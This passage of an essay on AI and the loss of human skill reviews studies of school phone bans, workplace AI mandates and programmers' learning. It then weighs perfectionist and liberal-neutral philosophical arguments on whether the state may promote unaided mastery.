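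In the only randomised trial of the four, Alp Sungu, Pradeep Kumar Choudhury and Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen assigned groups of students at ten colleges in India either to put their phones in a box before each lecture or to carry on as usual. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can classroom cell phone bans boost grades* describes the results for nearly 17,000 students. The largest American study, by Allcott and colleagues, used sales records from Yondr, which makes lockable phone pouches, to identify about 4,600 schools that had bought them. It compared those that adopted the pouches between 2023 and 2025 with similar schools that hadn't.

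| Study | Phone use | Marks | Discipline | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodyear and colleagues, England | 40 minutes a day less at school, no clear difference overall | No difference | No difference in classroom behaviour | No difference |
| Figlio and Özek, Florida | Down by half in middle schools and about 80% in high schools | Up 1.1 percentiles by the end of year two | Suspensions up 12% in year one, then mostly back to normal | Not studied |
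| Sungu and colleagues, India | Less in class, no change overall | Up 0.07 standard deviations | Fewer disruptions | No change |
| Allcott and colleagues, United States | Share of pupils using phones in class down from 61% to 13%, by teachers' estimates | No change on average | Suspensions up 16% in year one, then back to normal | Worse in year one, better by year two |

Bans reduce phone use at school. Teachers may overestimate the change because they can't see every phone, but the amount of location data from phones also fell at schools that used phone pouches, by about 30% within three years. Those data include adults' phones and phones that nobody is using, so the fall in pupils' use was probably larger. Bans may not reduce children's overall phone use, since English pupils at schools with restrictive phone policies seem to have made up the lost time after school.

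Gains in marks from school phone bans are small or absent. Florida's test scores rose by 3.5 to 4 percentiles in two years, but they could have risen for other reasons. The comparison between schools showed a gain of only 1.1 percentiles, though that may be an underestimate because the schools with little phone use also had the ban. In India, the gain would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, and weaker students gained roughly twice as much. An earlier version of the Indian study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025), put the average gain slightly higher, at 0.086 standard deviations. The blogger did not object to such policies but couldn't see why anyone would rank them among their top five hundred priorities.

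Allcott and colleagues had enough schools to rule out an average improvement of even 0.01 standard deviations. High schools did better by about 0.9 percentiles in mathematics, and middle schools did slightly worse. Most of the comparison schools also had some rule about phones, usually that pupils must keep them out of sight. The study therefore mostly compares locking phones away with weaker rules, and a ban might achieve more in a school that had no rule.

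Results elsewhere are just as mixed. Earlier studies found higher test scores after bans in England, Spain and Rio de Janeiro but not in Sweden. IRTIS's *A Ban on Mobile Phones in Schools Is Not a Universal Solution* (2026) reports that bans were associated with less distraction in 21 countries, but also with more disruption and weaker mathematics performance in several of them. LSE's *We shouldn't ban smartphones in the classroom for older teens* (2025) describes research in which phones helped older teenagers learn when teachers built them into the lesson.

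Both American studies found that suspensions rose in the first year. Pupils can get into trouble for breaking the new rule, and some who can't look at their phones may bother each other instead. In Florida, in-school suspensions of Black pupils rose by about 30%, with no significant change for white or Hispanic pupils. The increase mostly disappeared in the second year, though more slowly in middle and high schools.

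In the English study, pupils' average wellbeing score was 47 on a scale from 14 to 70, and the researchers counted 3 points as the smallest difference that matters. Pupils at restrictive schools scored about half a point lower, and the margin of error excluded a benefit of more than about 1 point. But most of these schools only told pupils to keep phones switched off in their bags, and the study compared schools at one moment, so it can't show what happens when a school introduces a ban. The American pouch study followed schools over time. Pupils' wellbeing fell by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first year but was 0.16 above its starting level by the second. The second-year result is encouraging for Haidt, but only schools that adopted pouches early had reached a second year, and they may differ from later ones.

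### Why this norm could change quickly

Most teachers wanted the bans. In a 2024 survey by the largest American teachers' union, 90% favoured banning phones during class and 83% supported restrictions for the whole day. Parents were more hesitant. In another survey that year, 56% thought pupils should sometimes be allowed to use phones at school. By 2026, parents in the Gallup survey leaned towards lockable pouches, while their children leaned against them about as strongly. Only one American pupil in ten supports banning phones in school, according to Figlio and Özek.

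So the pupils who had to give something up mostly didn't ask for it. This is compatible with the TikTok experiment, because a college student could want TikTok to vanish from campus for a month without wanting a teacher to lock up her phone, which also holds her messages, music and bus times. Experience may change some minds. Indian students who had been through the ban became more supportive of it, even though they worried slightly more about missing out. A rule can evidently gain some approval after it takes effect, and introducing one first is more promising than waiting for an ideal to spread.

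Schools also had unusual advantages. They have authority over children for six or seven hours a day, they can apply a rule to everyone at once, and teachers can see when a phone is out. The adults who passed these laws kept their own phones. Teachers in the Indian trial used theirs less in the phone-free classrooms, even though the rule didn't cover them, but that is very different from giving up a tool they needed for their work.

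Phone bans also do little to build skill. Nearly half of the improvement in Florida's middle and high schools could be due to pupils skipping fewer days, and American pupils whose schools used phone pouches did not report paying more attention in class. Removing a distraction gives pupils time, but what they learn depends on how they and their teachers use it. If pupils spend that time using a chatbot on a laptop, they may practise no more than before.

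A school could ban chatbots from lessons under the same authority it uses to ban phones, and check pupils' screens to enforce the ban. But the pupils' parents may have employers who expect them to use the same chatbots all day.

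## Workplaces where delegating to AI pays

Some employers already insist that their staff use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known cases. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, called effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools. Even without such a requirement, an employee whose colleagues deliver more with AI may look slow. Doing the work oneself to stay capable can therefore put an employee at a disadvantage, which can grow as more people delegate.

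### A tipping point

Suppose a person keeps up a skill only if

*v* + *s* + *b*/*N* > *c*

- *v* is the skill's private value to her, including any pleasure or pride she takes in it.
- *s* is the social reward, such as the respect of colleagues.
- *b* is the benefit that her skill brings to a group of *N* people, perhaps because she can catch a machine's mistakes. Her own share is *b*/*N*.
- *c* is the cost of practice, including any pay or promotion she gives up.

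Workers can get considerable value from doing a task themselves. In Bainbridge's example, managers had to stop the night shift from running the plant by hand. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, likewise found that people consider the value of doing an activity themselves as well as the risks and savings of handing it over.

Practising a skill puts people at a greater disadvantage as more of the others delegate, because they have to keep up with those who do. The same positional competition makes Go professionals study with engines. Suppose the disadvantage is *c* = 30 + 70*d*, where *d* is the share of people who delegate, and let *v* = 40, *b* = 200, *N* = 100 and *s* = 0. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The left side of the inequality is then 42. People keep the skill if nobody delegates, since *c* is 30, but drop it if everyone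 does, since *c* is 100. The tipping point is where 30 + 70*d* = 42, at a *d* of about 0.17.

| Share who delegate | Cost of practice | What a social norm must add |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | Nothing |
| 17% | 42 | Nothing yet |
| 50% | 65 | 23 |
| 100% | 100 | 58 |

A norm strong enough to reverse full delegation would have to add 58, more than the private value of the skill. A much weaker norm would be enough if it took hold early. The strong norm could end once fewer than 17% of people delegated, because people would then keep the skill without it.

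Russell's commons argument corresponds to the gap between *b*, the group's benefit from one person's skill, and *b*/*N*, her share of it. Even when everyone else delegates, her skill costs 100 and is worth 240 to her and the group together, but she receives only 42. In a team of three, her share of the group's benefit would be 67 instead of 2, and she would keep the skill whatever the others did. The model gives more reason for hope than the TikTok experiment, where the average student would have gone back to the app after everyone left.

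People differ in how much they value a skill, which makes the skill easier to lose. Suppose this value, *v*, is spread evenly between 0 and 80, so the average is still 40. Then 35% of people delegate even when practice is easiest. Their delegating makes practice harder for the rest, so 66% delegate, then 92%, and finally everyone. Only someone with a *v* above 98 would keep practising regardless, like the volunteers who hewed oak beams for decades before Notre-Dame burned.

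The most doubtful assumption is that the cost keeps rising. If employers paid more for a skill as it became scarce, the cost might level off or even fall.

### The order to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before they are merged into the main code. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. He and colleagues followed 802 of its developers through 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

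Output barely moved when the company announced the order. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as that developer used AI more. Average output went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, though some of this increase may have had other causes. The main estimate is that AI made developers about 1.46 times as productive on this measure, but the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two alternative methods gave an average gain of only 14% to 18%, though He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

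If the main estimate is right, an engineer who once kept up with her colleagues but refused to use AI would now merge about two-thirds as many pull requests as they do. Her manager would see this every month but might never see that she understood the code better. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. People who maintain older code may therefore lose less by working without AI and face less pressure to use it.

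The extra output put pressure on the people who checked it. Pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Engineers did not have to undo more of the changes afterwards, so quality doesn't seem to have dropped suddenly, though that measure could miss problems that build up slowly. He and colleagues didn't test anyone's skill, but they point out that engineers learn from reviewing one another's code, and an approval without comment probably teaches very little.

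Results from public AI projects are less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that pull requests made with AI were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that they were less likely to break a large problem into parts or step through code to find a fault when working with AI, though they would need these habits to check the AI's work closely.

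### Learning a new tool at work

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, ready-made Python code for running several tasks at once. Half, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio and then took a quiz without AI.

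The AI group scored about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%. The paper gives the gap as 17%, but 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is closer to 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The score gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI improved at this because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

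The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix faults | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
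| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI, and took only two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. If that held in ordinary work, learning would take little extra time and many people might keep it up. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked more questions. Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the research, acknowledges that the study doesn't show these habits caused the better scores. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a month later.

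Full delegation probably saves more time now. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, whereas a coding agent can write and test a program from a short instruction. For this reason, Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

Deadlines also make it harder to choose the slower way. In the first trial run of the experiment, 35% of the people Shen and Tamkin told to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after explicit warnings, and they stopped only when the researchers moved to a platform where they could record screens. Asking people not to use AI failed to stop many of them during an hour's experiment, so it is unlikely to work over a busy year at work.

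Some junior developers set rules for themselves. One of the 13 interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) won't use any function without understanding the reason for it. Most of the 13 said that learning with AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. Nearly all had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write a piece of code, and now asked about the company's conventions or the overall design. That saves the senior engineers time but gives them fewer chances to notice what a junior doesn't understand.

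### The case for pessimism

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think competition could eventually stop rewarding human ability at all. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to rivals that let AI decide. An expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system as soon as it has the computers to run it. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff that have few equivalents for AI.

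The decline could begin before machines are good enough to take over. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for firms and individuals who expect AI to do a task and so stop investing in learning it. In the illustrative model, 10% of people delegate today, which puts the cost of practice at 37 and makes the skill worth keeping. But a student who expects half of them to delegate by the time she qualifies will plan for a cost of 65 and never start. Her decision also helps make the forecast come true, because employers have one fewer trained person to hire.

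David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, expects investors to ask why they should fund human learning when machines offer better returns. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that this could happen even if everyone loved humans and wanted to empower them. Letting a human surgeon operate would seem as irresponsible as letting a visiting child do it. He also expects countries that let their people participate meaningfully to be at a disadvantage against those that don't. Good advice from AI might help people coordinate, and he isn't sure whether that or the competitive pressure will prevail. But people can fail to prevent a disaster they all see coming, as he thinks may have happened before the First World War.

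The final stage of this argument about incentives depends on AI becoming better than people at almost everything, including checking other AI. The incentives apply only where someone else is buying the result, so they don't directly threaten playing chess or keeping a diary, though people may have less energy for these after a day of approving a machine's work.

Firms that neglect human skill can also lose out to competitors if the neglect leads to costly failures, but this happens least reliably where failures are rare. Suppose a firm spends $2 million a year on people who prevent a $100 million failure that would otherwise happen once in 40 years on average. The failure would cost an average of $2.5 million a year, so the spending is worthwhile. But a rival that doesn't spend the money has a 78% chance of getting through the next ten years without a failure. If it does, it will have saved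 $20 million and may have bought the careful firm.

### Will firms pay for people who can check?

The most practical reply to the pessimists is that firms using AI need people who can tell when it is wrong. If fewer people learn this skill, those who have it should earn more, which will give others a reason to learn it. Shen and Tamkin's results support the claim that firms need such people, because the programmers who relied most heavily on AI did poorly on the questions that a checker has to answer.

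The company with the target to double output ran short of human checkers. It found more of them, but covered most of the shortage with automated review. That may have been sensible, since the amount of work its engineers had to undo didn't rise. The case suggests that a shortage of checkers can raise demand for checking software more than demand for skilled people. Even firms that want skilled people may leave it to their rivals to train them.

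Employers can address this without waiting for rivals. He and colleagues recommend that employers set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. Employers should also decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and track the code that nobody reads any more. An hour spent on a careful review would then count towards an engineer's targets instead of setting them back.

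### Paying to keep a decision

People sometimes give up money to decide for themselves. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Participants could make a decision themselves or delegate it to a partner, and the researchers found the terms that made each person indifferent between the two. In a separate stage, participants valued gambles equivalent to the two options, with no decision attached. Most had required a better gamble to give up the decision, so they valued deciding for its own sake.

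The partner in that experiment was a person, but something similar seems to happen with AI. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on negotiation, found that some people preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, because they wanted to stay in control. The paper tentatively suggests that they may have given up some profit as a result.

Customers may also want a human to decide. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked representative samples in six countries to choose between a human and an algorithm in ten situations, most of them involving serious risks. A strong majority preferred the human in every country. The choices were hypothetical, with no money at stake, and the preference may weaken as people learn more. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, participants became more willing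 to rely on an algorithm when they were told how well it performed.

The bigger difficulty is that a person can keep the right to decide while losing the ability. A manager who reads an AI's recommendation and clicks "approve" still has that right, as does an engineer who approves code without comment, and both may feel in control. The wish to decide will preserve skill only among people who also want to decide well and can tell when they don't.

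### What could change the balance

Much work faces no foreign competition. Patients in an emergency go to the nearest hospital, and courts can't send their cases abroad to be judged. A country could protect human skill in such work at its own expense. It has less freedom to do so in software it sells abroad, and even less in its armed forces.

Protected practice time would lower the cost to the worker. If employers in the illustrative model covered the basic cost of 30, the tipping point would move from 17% to 60%, because people would then compare their 42 with the 70*d* that competition adds. But at full delegation the remaining cost would be 70, still more than 42, so practice time is better at preventing the loss of a skill than at bringing it back. Two hours of practice in a 40-hour week would also take up 5% of paid working time. A hospital could add that expense to its budget, but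 a software firm might lose contracts to a foreign rival that skipped the practice.

Professional standards could require people to show they can work without AI, much as airline pilots must show they can fly without autopilot. A test of reading scans without AI could cover even doctors in other countries, because a hospital controls who reads its patients' scans. Most programmers need no licence, and a country that introduced one could enforce it on software sold at home but not on the foreign firms that compete with its exporters abroad.

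Liability could make careless delegation more expensive. In the example of the rare failure, the rival would have more reason to pay for checkers if it had to compensate everyone it harmed, and if its insurer charged more for doing without them. But once an AI reads scans more accurately than doctors do, a court might find a hospital negligent for not using it, the same problem Duvenaud's human surgeon faces. Liability would protect skill only if it depended on whether the person who approved the work was able to check it. Injured customers may also struggle to collect money from a foreign supplier with no assets in the country. Making the importer responsible would help with goods and services, but not with the threat from a rival's army.

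An agreement across an industry would bind competitors equally, like the ban on engines in chess. The 2023 Hollywood writers' contract, for example, bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. Writers may still use it with the studio's consent, so the contract protects their choice more than their skill. Rival firms that agreed among themselves to limit a productive technology might break competition law, since their customers could pay more, so a union or a government would probably have to be involved.

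Foreign firms don't have to sign an agreement, and studios can buy films made elsewhere. A military agreement would have to be a treaty between rivals, each of which would gain by secretly breaking it. Inspectors can count missiles but would find it much harder to establish whether another country's officers still plan operations without AI.

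## Whether a liberal society may promote mastery

A government that required practice time at work, or taxed people for relying on AI, would be pushing its citizens towards a way of life that some of them don't want. A taxpayer happy to let a machine do her thinking could fairly ask why this is the state's business. Russell's call for a cultural movement raises the same question, and his own book contains some of the best reasons to be wary of it.

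### Russell on changing what people want

Russell wants machines to serve people's preferences, whatever they are. In the chapter before his call for a movement, he asks what should happen when those preferences can change. He considers the economist John Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy, which seems to entitle everyone to their own preferences without interference. Russell doesn't think this can be quite right, because every experience changes people's preferences a little, and even a useful household robot would do so.

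Still, he finds it hard to justify deliberately changing people's preferences. It is unclear whether to judge the change by the preferences a person had before it or by those she has afterwards. She also has no obvious reason to agree to it. If she prefers A to B, and knows that some experience would make her prefer B, having the experience would only lead her to choose the option she now likes less.

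His partial answer is to look for "preference-neutral" processes, which people can go through without expecting to come out with any particular preference. His examples include travelling, joining a lively intellectual community and spending time alone to think. He compares these processes to an experiment whose result nobody knows in advance, and suggests giving every high-school student the chance to live for a few months in at least two other cultures. Nudges, which arrange people's choices so that they save more or eat better, don't seem neutral to him because each assumes a particular idea of a better life.

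A campaign for mastery isn't neutral either, since its organisers know what they want people to prefer. Russell warns of the risks of "intentional preference engineering on a global scale" and advises "extreme caution", but eleven pages later he recommends almost the same thing as the cure for enfeeblement.

His own ideas suggest two ways to make the movement more acceptable. One is a real experiment, in which a school could have its pupils work for a term with AI and a term without it, then let them decide which they preferred. That would be neutral if the teachers were willing to accept either answer. But a term is long enough for pupils to feel the effort of learning something hard and usually too short for them to become good at it, so the trial would favour working with AI.

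The other solution comes from Russell's example of a woman who wants to stop wanting so much cake. He points out that she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference. Many people may feel the same about thinking for themselves. Russell suggests tools that show the long-term consequences of a decision, which would help such people without changing what they want. The "myopic, lazy humans" he worries about may include many of them, because a short-sighted person can fail to do what she thinks best.

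That leaves people who really don't mind losing their skills. Anyone who wants to justify changing their minds has to claim that mastery would be better for them whether they want it or not.

### The case for developing human powers

Philosophers call this kind of claim perfectionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) divides it into two types. Some perfectionists say that a good life develops what is central to human nature, such as reason. Others list things that are good to have or do, such as friendship and knowledge. In politics, perfectionists hold that the state may promote good ways of living and discourage worthless ones. They generally don't want the state to promote a religion, according to the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Perfectionism* (2022).

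John Stuart Mill gave the idea its best-known liberal form in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people exercise their judgement only when they make choices, and that mental powers, like muscles, improve only by being used. He imagined "automatons in human form" that could build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and say prayers. He thought that exchanging people for these machines would be a considerable loss because the most important thing human beings can work on is themselves, a reason that would hold even if the machines never made a mistake.

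Mill is an awkward ally for a cultural movement, though, because he wanted people to choose their own plan of life and thought the main threat to this in his day was pressure to conform. Suppose an office worker learns to write unaided because her colleagues would sneer at her otherwise. Mill says that a person who follows custom makes no choice, so he would doubt that the pressure had made her any more independent, even though she had learned to write.

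Immanuel Kant considered a comfortable man who lets his talents rust and lives for pleasure. Kant admitted that a whole world of such people could carry on, which is close to what Russell fears. But he held that no rational being could will such a world, because talents are useful for all sorts of purposes. This reason gets weaker if machines can serve those purposes better. Kant also thought that people owe it to their own humanity to develop their abilities, a duty that doesn't depend on what machines can do. However, he denied that anyone has a duty to perfect other people. People have to do most of that work themselves, and others can only improve the conditions in which they do it.

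The most systematic modern version of perfectionism is in Thomas Hurka's book *Perfectionism* (1993). According to Gilabert's *Perfectionism and Dignity*, the capacities that count in Hurka's theory are physical capacities and theoretical and practical rationality. Under Hurka's theory, everyone should pursue the greatest development of all human beings. This is demanding, but it needn't be illiberal. A perfectionist who counts self-direction among the goods has a strong reason to protect liberty, as Hurka explains in a 2021 encyclopedia article also titled *Perfectionism*.

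Perfectionists also disagree about whose achievements matter most. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks that fostering the best is just as important as spreading what is good enough, and that a society can foster the best only if it accepts unequal accomplishment. On that view, a government might do better to support twenty superb carpenters than to teach a million people basic carpentry. A perfectionist could therefore reject Russell's hope of general competence and be satisfied with a few masters. Other perfectionists give equal weight to equal improvements, whoever makes them.

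Joseph Raz offers a more promising basis for public policy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. Autonomy, on his account, requires certain mental abilities, independence from other people's control, and an adequate range of worthwhile options. He imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. The man makes choices all day but has almost no autonomy. A passenger on Russell's cruise ship would have many more options, but if they were all about what to consume, she might not be much more autonomous.

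Many worthwhile options exist only while enough people keep them going. Nobody can become an oak-frame carpenter if there are no masters to learn from and no customers for the frames. Raz therefore thinks the state may support good options, preferably by subsidy and encouragement, because force damages the autonomy that the state's support is meant to serve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his warning that strict neutrality "would undermine the chances of survival of many cherished aspects of our culture". His argument supports keeping many kinds of skill available while leaving people free to take up none of them.

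### Surroundings that discourage effort

Raz wrote more than 35 years before ChatGPT appeared, but Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, applies perfectionism to AI directly. She accepts that people may lose skills like basket-weaving or coding without harm, but she worries about the loss of broader capacities to reason, form relationships, create, and persist with something difficult. Exercising these capacities well is part of a good life, so a machine that delivers the result can't replace them. Similarly, standing on the summit of Everest is valuable because of the climb, which someone who arrives by helicopter misses.

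People develop these capacities slowly, with help from others who have and value them. Someone who has only ever reasoned in a shallow way may never find out why reasoning well is worth the trouble. If that happens to enough people, the next generation will have few teachers who can show them why. Ferdman therefore thinks it unrealistic to expect individuals to resist as "virtuous superheroes". She argues that people have a duty to one another to provide surroundings that encourage these capacities, and calls surroundings that restrict the capacities "capacity-hostile".

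Ferdman's main example is an AI assistant that organises someone's life by scheduling the day, proposing a plan for finding a partner and advising on a quarrel with a friend. The plans may be excellent, but the user gets used to following plans instead of making them. Ferdman would prefer assistants that limit how long people use them, make unexpected suggestions and encourage users to manage alone. In the summary of a talk, she goes further and favours regulation against hostile AI environments.

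Ferdman is right that a market left to itself still shapes people's habits. *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* notes that companies are building AI assistants into email, document and coding tools, so that working unaided takes deliberate effort. But a regulator would find her test difficult to apply. She allows that an assistant does no harm if people use the time it saves to develop their capacities elsewhere. The same product could therefore harm one customer and help another, and the regulator couldn't tell which by examining the software.

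Her distinction between skills and capacities is also less clear than it seems. Mental training seldom improves performance on very different tasks, so "reasoning" may consist largely of many particular skills. If so, a programmer who stops coding may lose some of the ability to reason, and a government would have to choose which skills to protect.

### Why the state might stay neutral

Liberal neutrality would spare governments that choice. Its supporters can agree that mastery is a fine thing. They object to the state promoting it on those grounds, and they put the objection in different ways:

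- The state should promote a way of life only if the people under its authority consent.
- It should aim to promote one only if there is a consensus in society for doing so.
- It should never justify its actions by an idea of the good life about which reasonable people disagree.

These versions could lead to different decisions about a campaign for unaided skill. If nearly everyone admired such skill, the version based on consensus would permit the campaign, while the last might still forbid it because a reasonable minority disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that relying on consensus would also let a state promote a religion that almost everyone believed in.

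John Rawls, the most influential neutralist, was quite sympathetic to the pleasures of skill. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he proposed the Aristotelian Principle, that other things equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as the ability grows or the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and draughts will generally prefer chess. Rawls also thought that watching others do something well makes people want to do it themselves.

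If he was right, people who have become good at something will often carry on without encouragement. The principle offers less help to beginners, who put in the effort without getting much of the pleasure and have the most reason to ask a chatbot.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls refused to let the state enforce excellence or fund opera and universities simply because they are valuable in themselves. De Araújo (2024) argues in *A compatibilidade entre o perfeccionismo moderado de Joseph Chan* that the Aristotelian Principle leaves room for a moderate perfectionism within Rawls's theory. Rawls later relaxed his position somewhat in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he applied the strict limits on public argument mainly to constitutional essentials and basic justice, and left matters such as museum funding to ordinary legislation.

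Jonathan Quong takes a stricter view in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), arguing that perfectionist policies are usually paternalist even when they force nobody to do anything. Suppose a government offers each citizen £200 off a writing course instead of £200 in cash. Anyone who wanted the course could have spent the cash on it, so the natural explanation for the discount is that officials expect people to spend cash less wisely. Quong thinks this fails to treat adults as free and equal citizens.

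This is a good objection to the discount, but it doesn't apply as well to every subsidy. If the writing course will close unless thirty people enrol, no one can save it with her own £200, however wisely she chooses. The government could keep the course open without assuming that anyone had poor judgement. It would still have to explain why it was saving a writing course rather than a bowling alley, and that explanation might well be perfectionist even though it wasn't paternalist.

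Neutralists also appeal to respect for persons. Many people have built their lives around their beliefs about what is worthwhile, so a government that rejects those beliefs seems to treat them as lesser citizens. Critics reply that people can change their minds, and that a state respects their ability to think when it openly gives its reasons. Few people's sense of who they are depends on having a chatbot write their emails, so an official campaign against that habit would be much less insulting than one against a religion. But a disabled student who relies on ChatGPT for daily work could reasonably feel insulted.

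### A life of ease

A plainer objection to promoting mastery is that an easy life may be a reasonable choice. A nurse who spends her days looking after other people might let a chatbot handle her letters, tax return and holiday plans because she would rather spend the evening in her garden, and it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

Most perfectionists would agree with the objector that there are many good lives that nobody can rank, and that nursing, gardening and friendship all exercise human abilities. Perfectionists disagree with the objector about a life that exercises almost none. Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure was counting blades of grass on lawns, and concluded that counting grass really was this man's good. A perfectionist would say that he was wasting his life. No experiment could settle that disagreement, so the perfectionist's view is a poor basis for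 a policy that everyone has to pay for.

Mill admired developed abilities, but he thought punishing idleness in itself would be tyranny. *On Liberty* makes exceptions for people who break a contract or receive public support. The second exception covered relatively few people in 1859. If machines did most of the work and most people lived on a public income, it could cover nearly everyone, so a liberal today should probably drop it.

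Mill also denied that people had the right to sell themselves into slavery, because doing so gives up all later freedom. Someone might similarly argue that nobody should be free to become helpless. The comparison is weak at present, because a chatbot user gives up nothing permanently. It would be stronger if researchers found that chatbot use causes lasting atrophy.

### Reasons that don't depend on an ideal

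A state that is neutral about the good life can still do quite a lot to promote mastery. Whatever their religion or values, patients want a doctor who notices the AI's mistakes, and sailors want to reach port if GPS fails. These reasons of safety and resilience justify training particular people for as long as the machines remain fallible.

Citizenship gives the state a reason to train everybody. Mill defended juries and local self-government partly because they exercise people's judgement, even when officials could do the work better. He thought a free constitution couldn't last without such practice. He admired the Americans of his time because any group of them, left without a government, could improvise one. A neutralist can accept much of this argument, because people with very different ideals all have an interest in keeping their rulers under control.

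A neutral state can also help people do what they already want. If most programmers would like to keep their skills but each loses work by practising, a rule giving them all practice time would solve a collective action problem without any official having to decide that programming is noble. This argument holds only if programmers do want to keep their skills, so a government should check first, preferably by asking what people would give up for the rule, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with TikTok.

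Children are different because they can't yet choose for themselves. In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that they have a "right to an open future", which adults can violate long before a child is old enough to use it, by closing off lives she might later have chosen. He discussed Amish parents who ended their children's schooling early. A school that let chatbots do all the writing could also close off options, because a woman of 25 who never learned to write has much less choice about whether to do it.

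Feinberg's right to an open future best supports teaching abilities that many later choices depend on, such as reading, arithmetic and following an argument. It can't require teaching every ability, because an hour spent learning the piano can't be spent learning something else. Today it probably includes learning to use AI well, since a child who had never used it would also find many careers closed.

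### Leaving ideals to civil society

Neutralists still expect a society to have ideals. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argued in 1989 that civil society, including families, churches, clubs and universities, is where people should work out which ways of life are worth having, and that the state should stay out of it. Friends can tell someone that she is wasting her talents, and she can ignore them without breaking a law or losing a benefit. To keep a good range of options alive, Kymlicka suggested tax credits for people who donate to cultural projects of their choice, so that public money would help without an official ranking the projects. *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Wall, 2017) refers to Joseph Chan's related distinction between state-centred and multi-centred perfectionism.

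The contest may be very unequal, however. A debating club has a few volunteers, while the companies that sell AI have enormous budgets and often profit when people use it more. Mill, who saw a similar problem with the drink trade, opposed banning alcohol but thought the dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness justified some restrictions on them. A neutral state could likewise limit AI products designed to create dependence, as long as it aimed to prevent manipulation rather than to make its citizens more accomplished.

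### Four policies

These philosophers' views agree more often than their disputes suggest. The table applies their views to four policies that none of them wrote about in this form, so the answers are inferences from their arguments.

| Policy | Mill | A neutral state | Civil society, on Kymlicka's view | A perfectionist state, on Raz's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory exams without AI | For children, up to a minimum | Where citizenship, safety or an open future requires them | Clubs and guilds offer harder tests | Also for skills valued for their own sake |
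| Subsidies for crafts | Probably left to volunteers | For a practical reason, or perhaps by an ordinary vote | Donors choose, perhaps with tax credits | Yes, to keep a worthwhile option alive |
| A tax on AI use | Only to raise money the state needs anyway | To cover harm to others | No role | Possible, but clumsy |
| A public campaign | Yes, as advice | Facts about risks and benefits | Makes the case for an ideal | Yes, if it gives honest reasons |

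**Exams** have the widest support. Mill proposed a public examination for every child, beginning with reading and repeated each year on a growing range of subjects, so that children would retain what they had learned. A father whose child failed might be fined. Mill disliked state schools, which he thought moulded people "to be exactly like one another", and wanted the examiners to stick to facts. A yearly supervised test without AI would fit his plan well.

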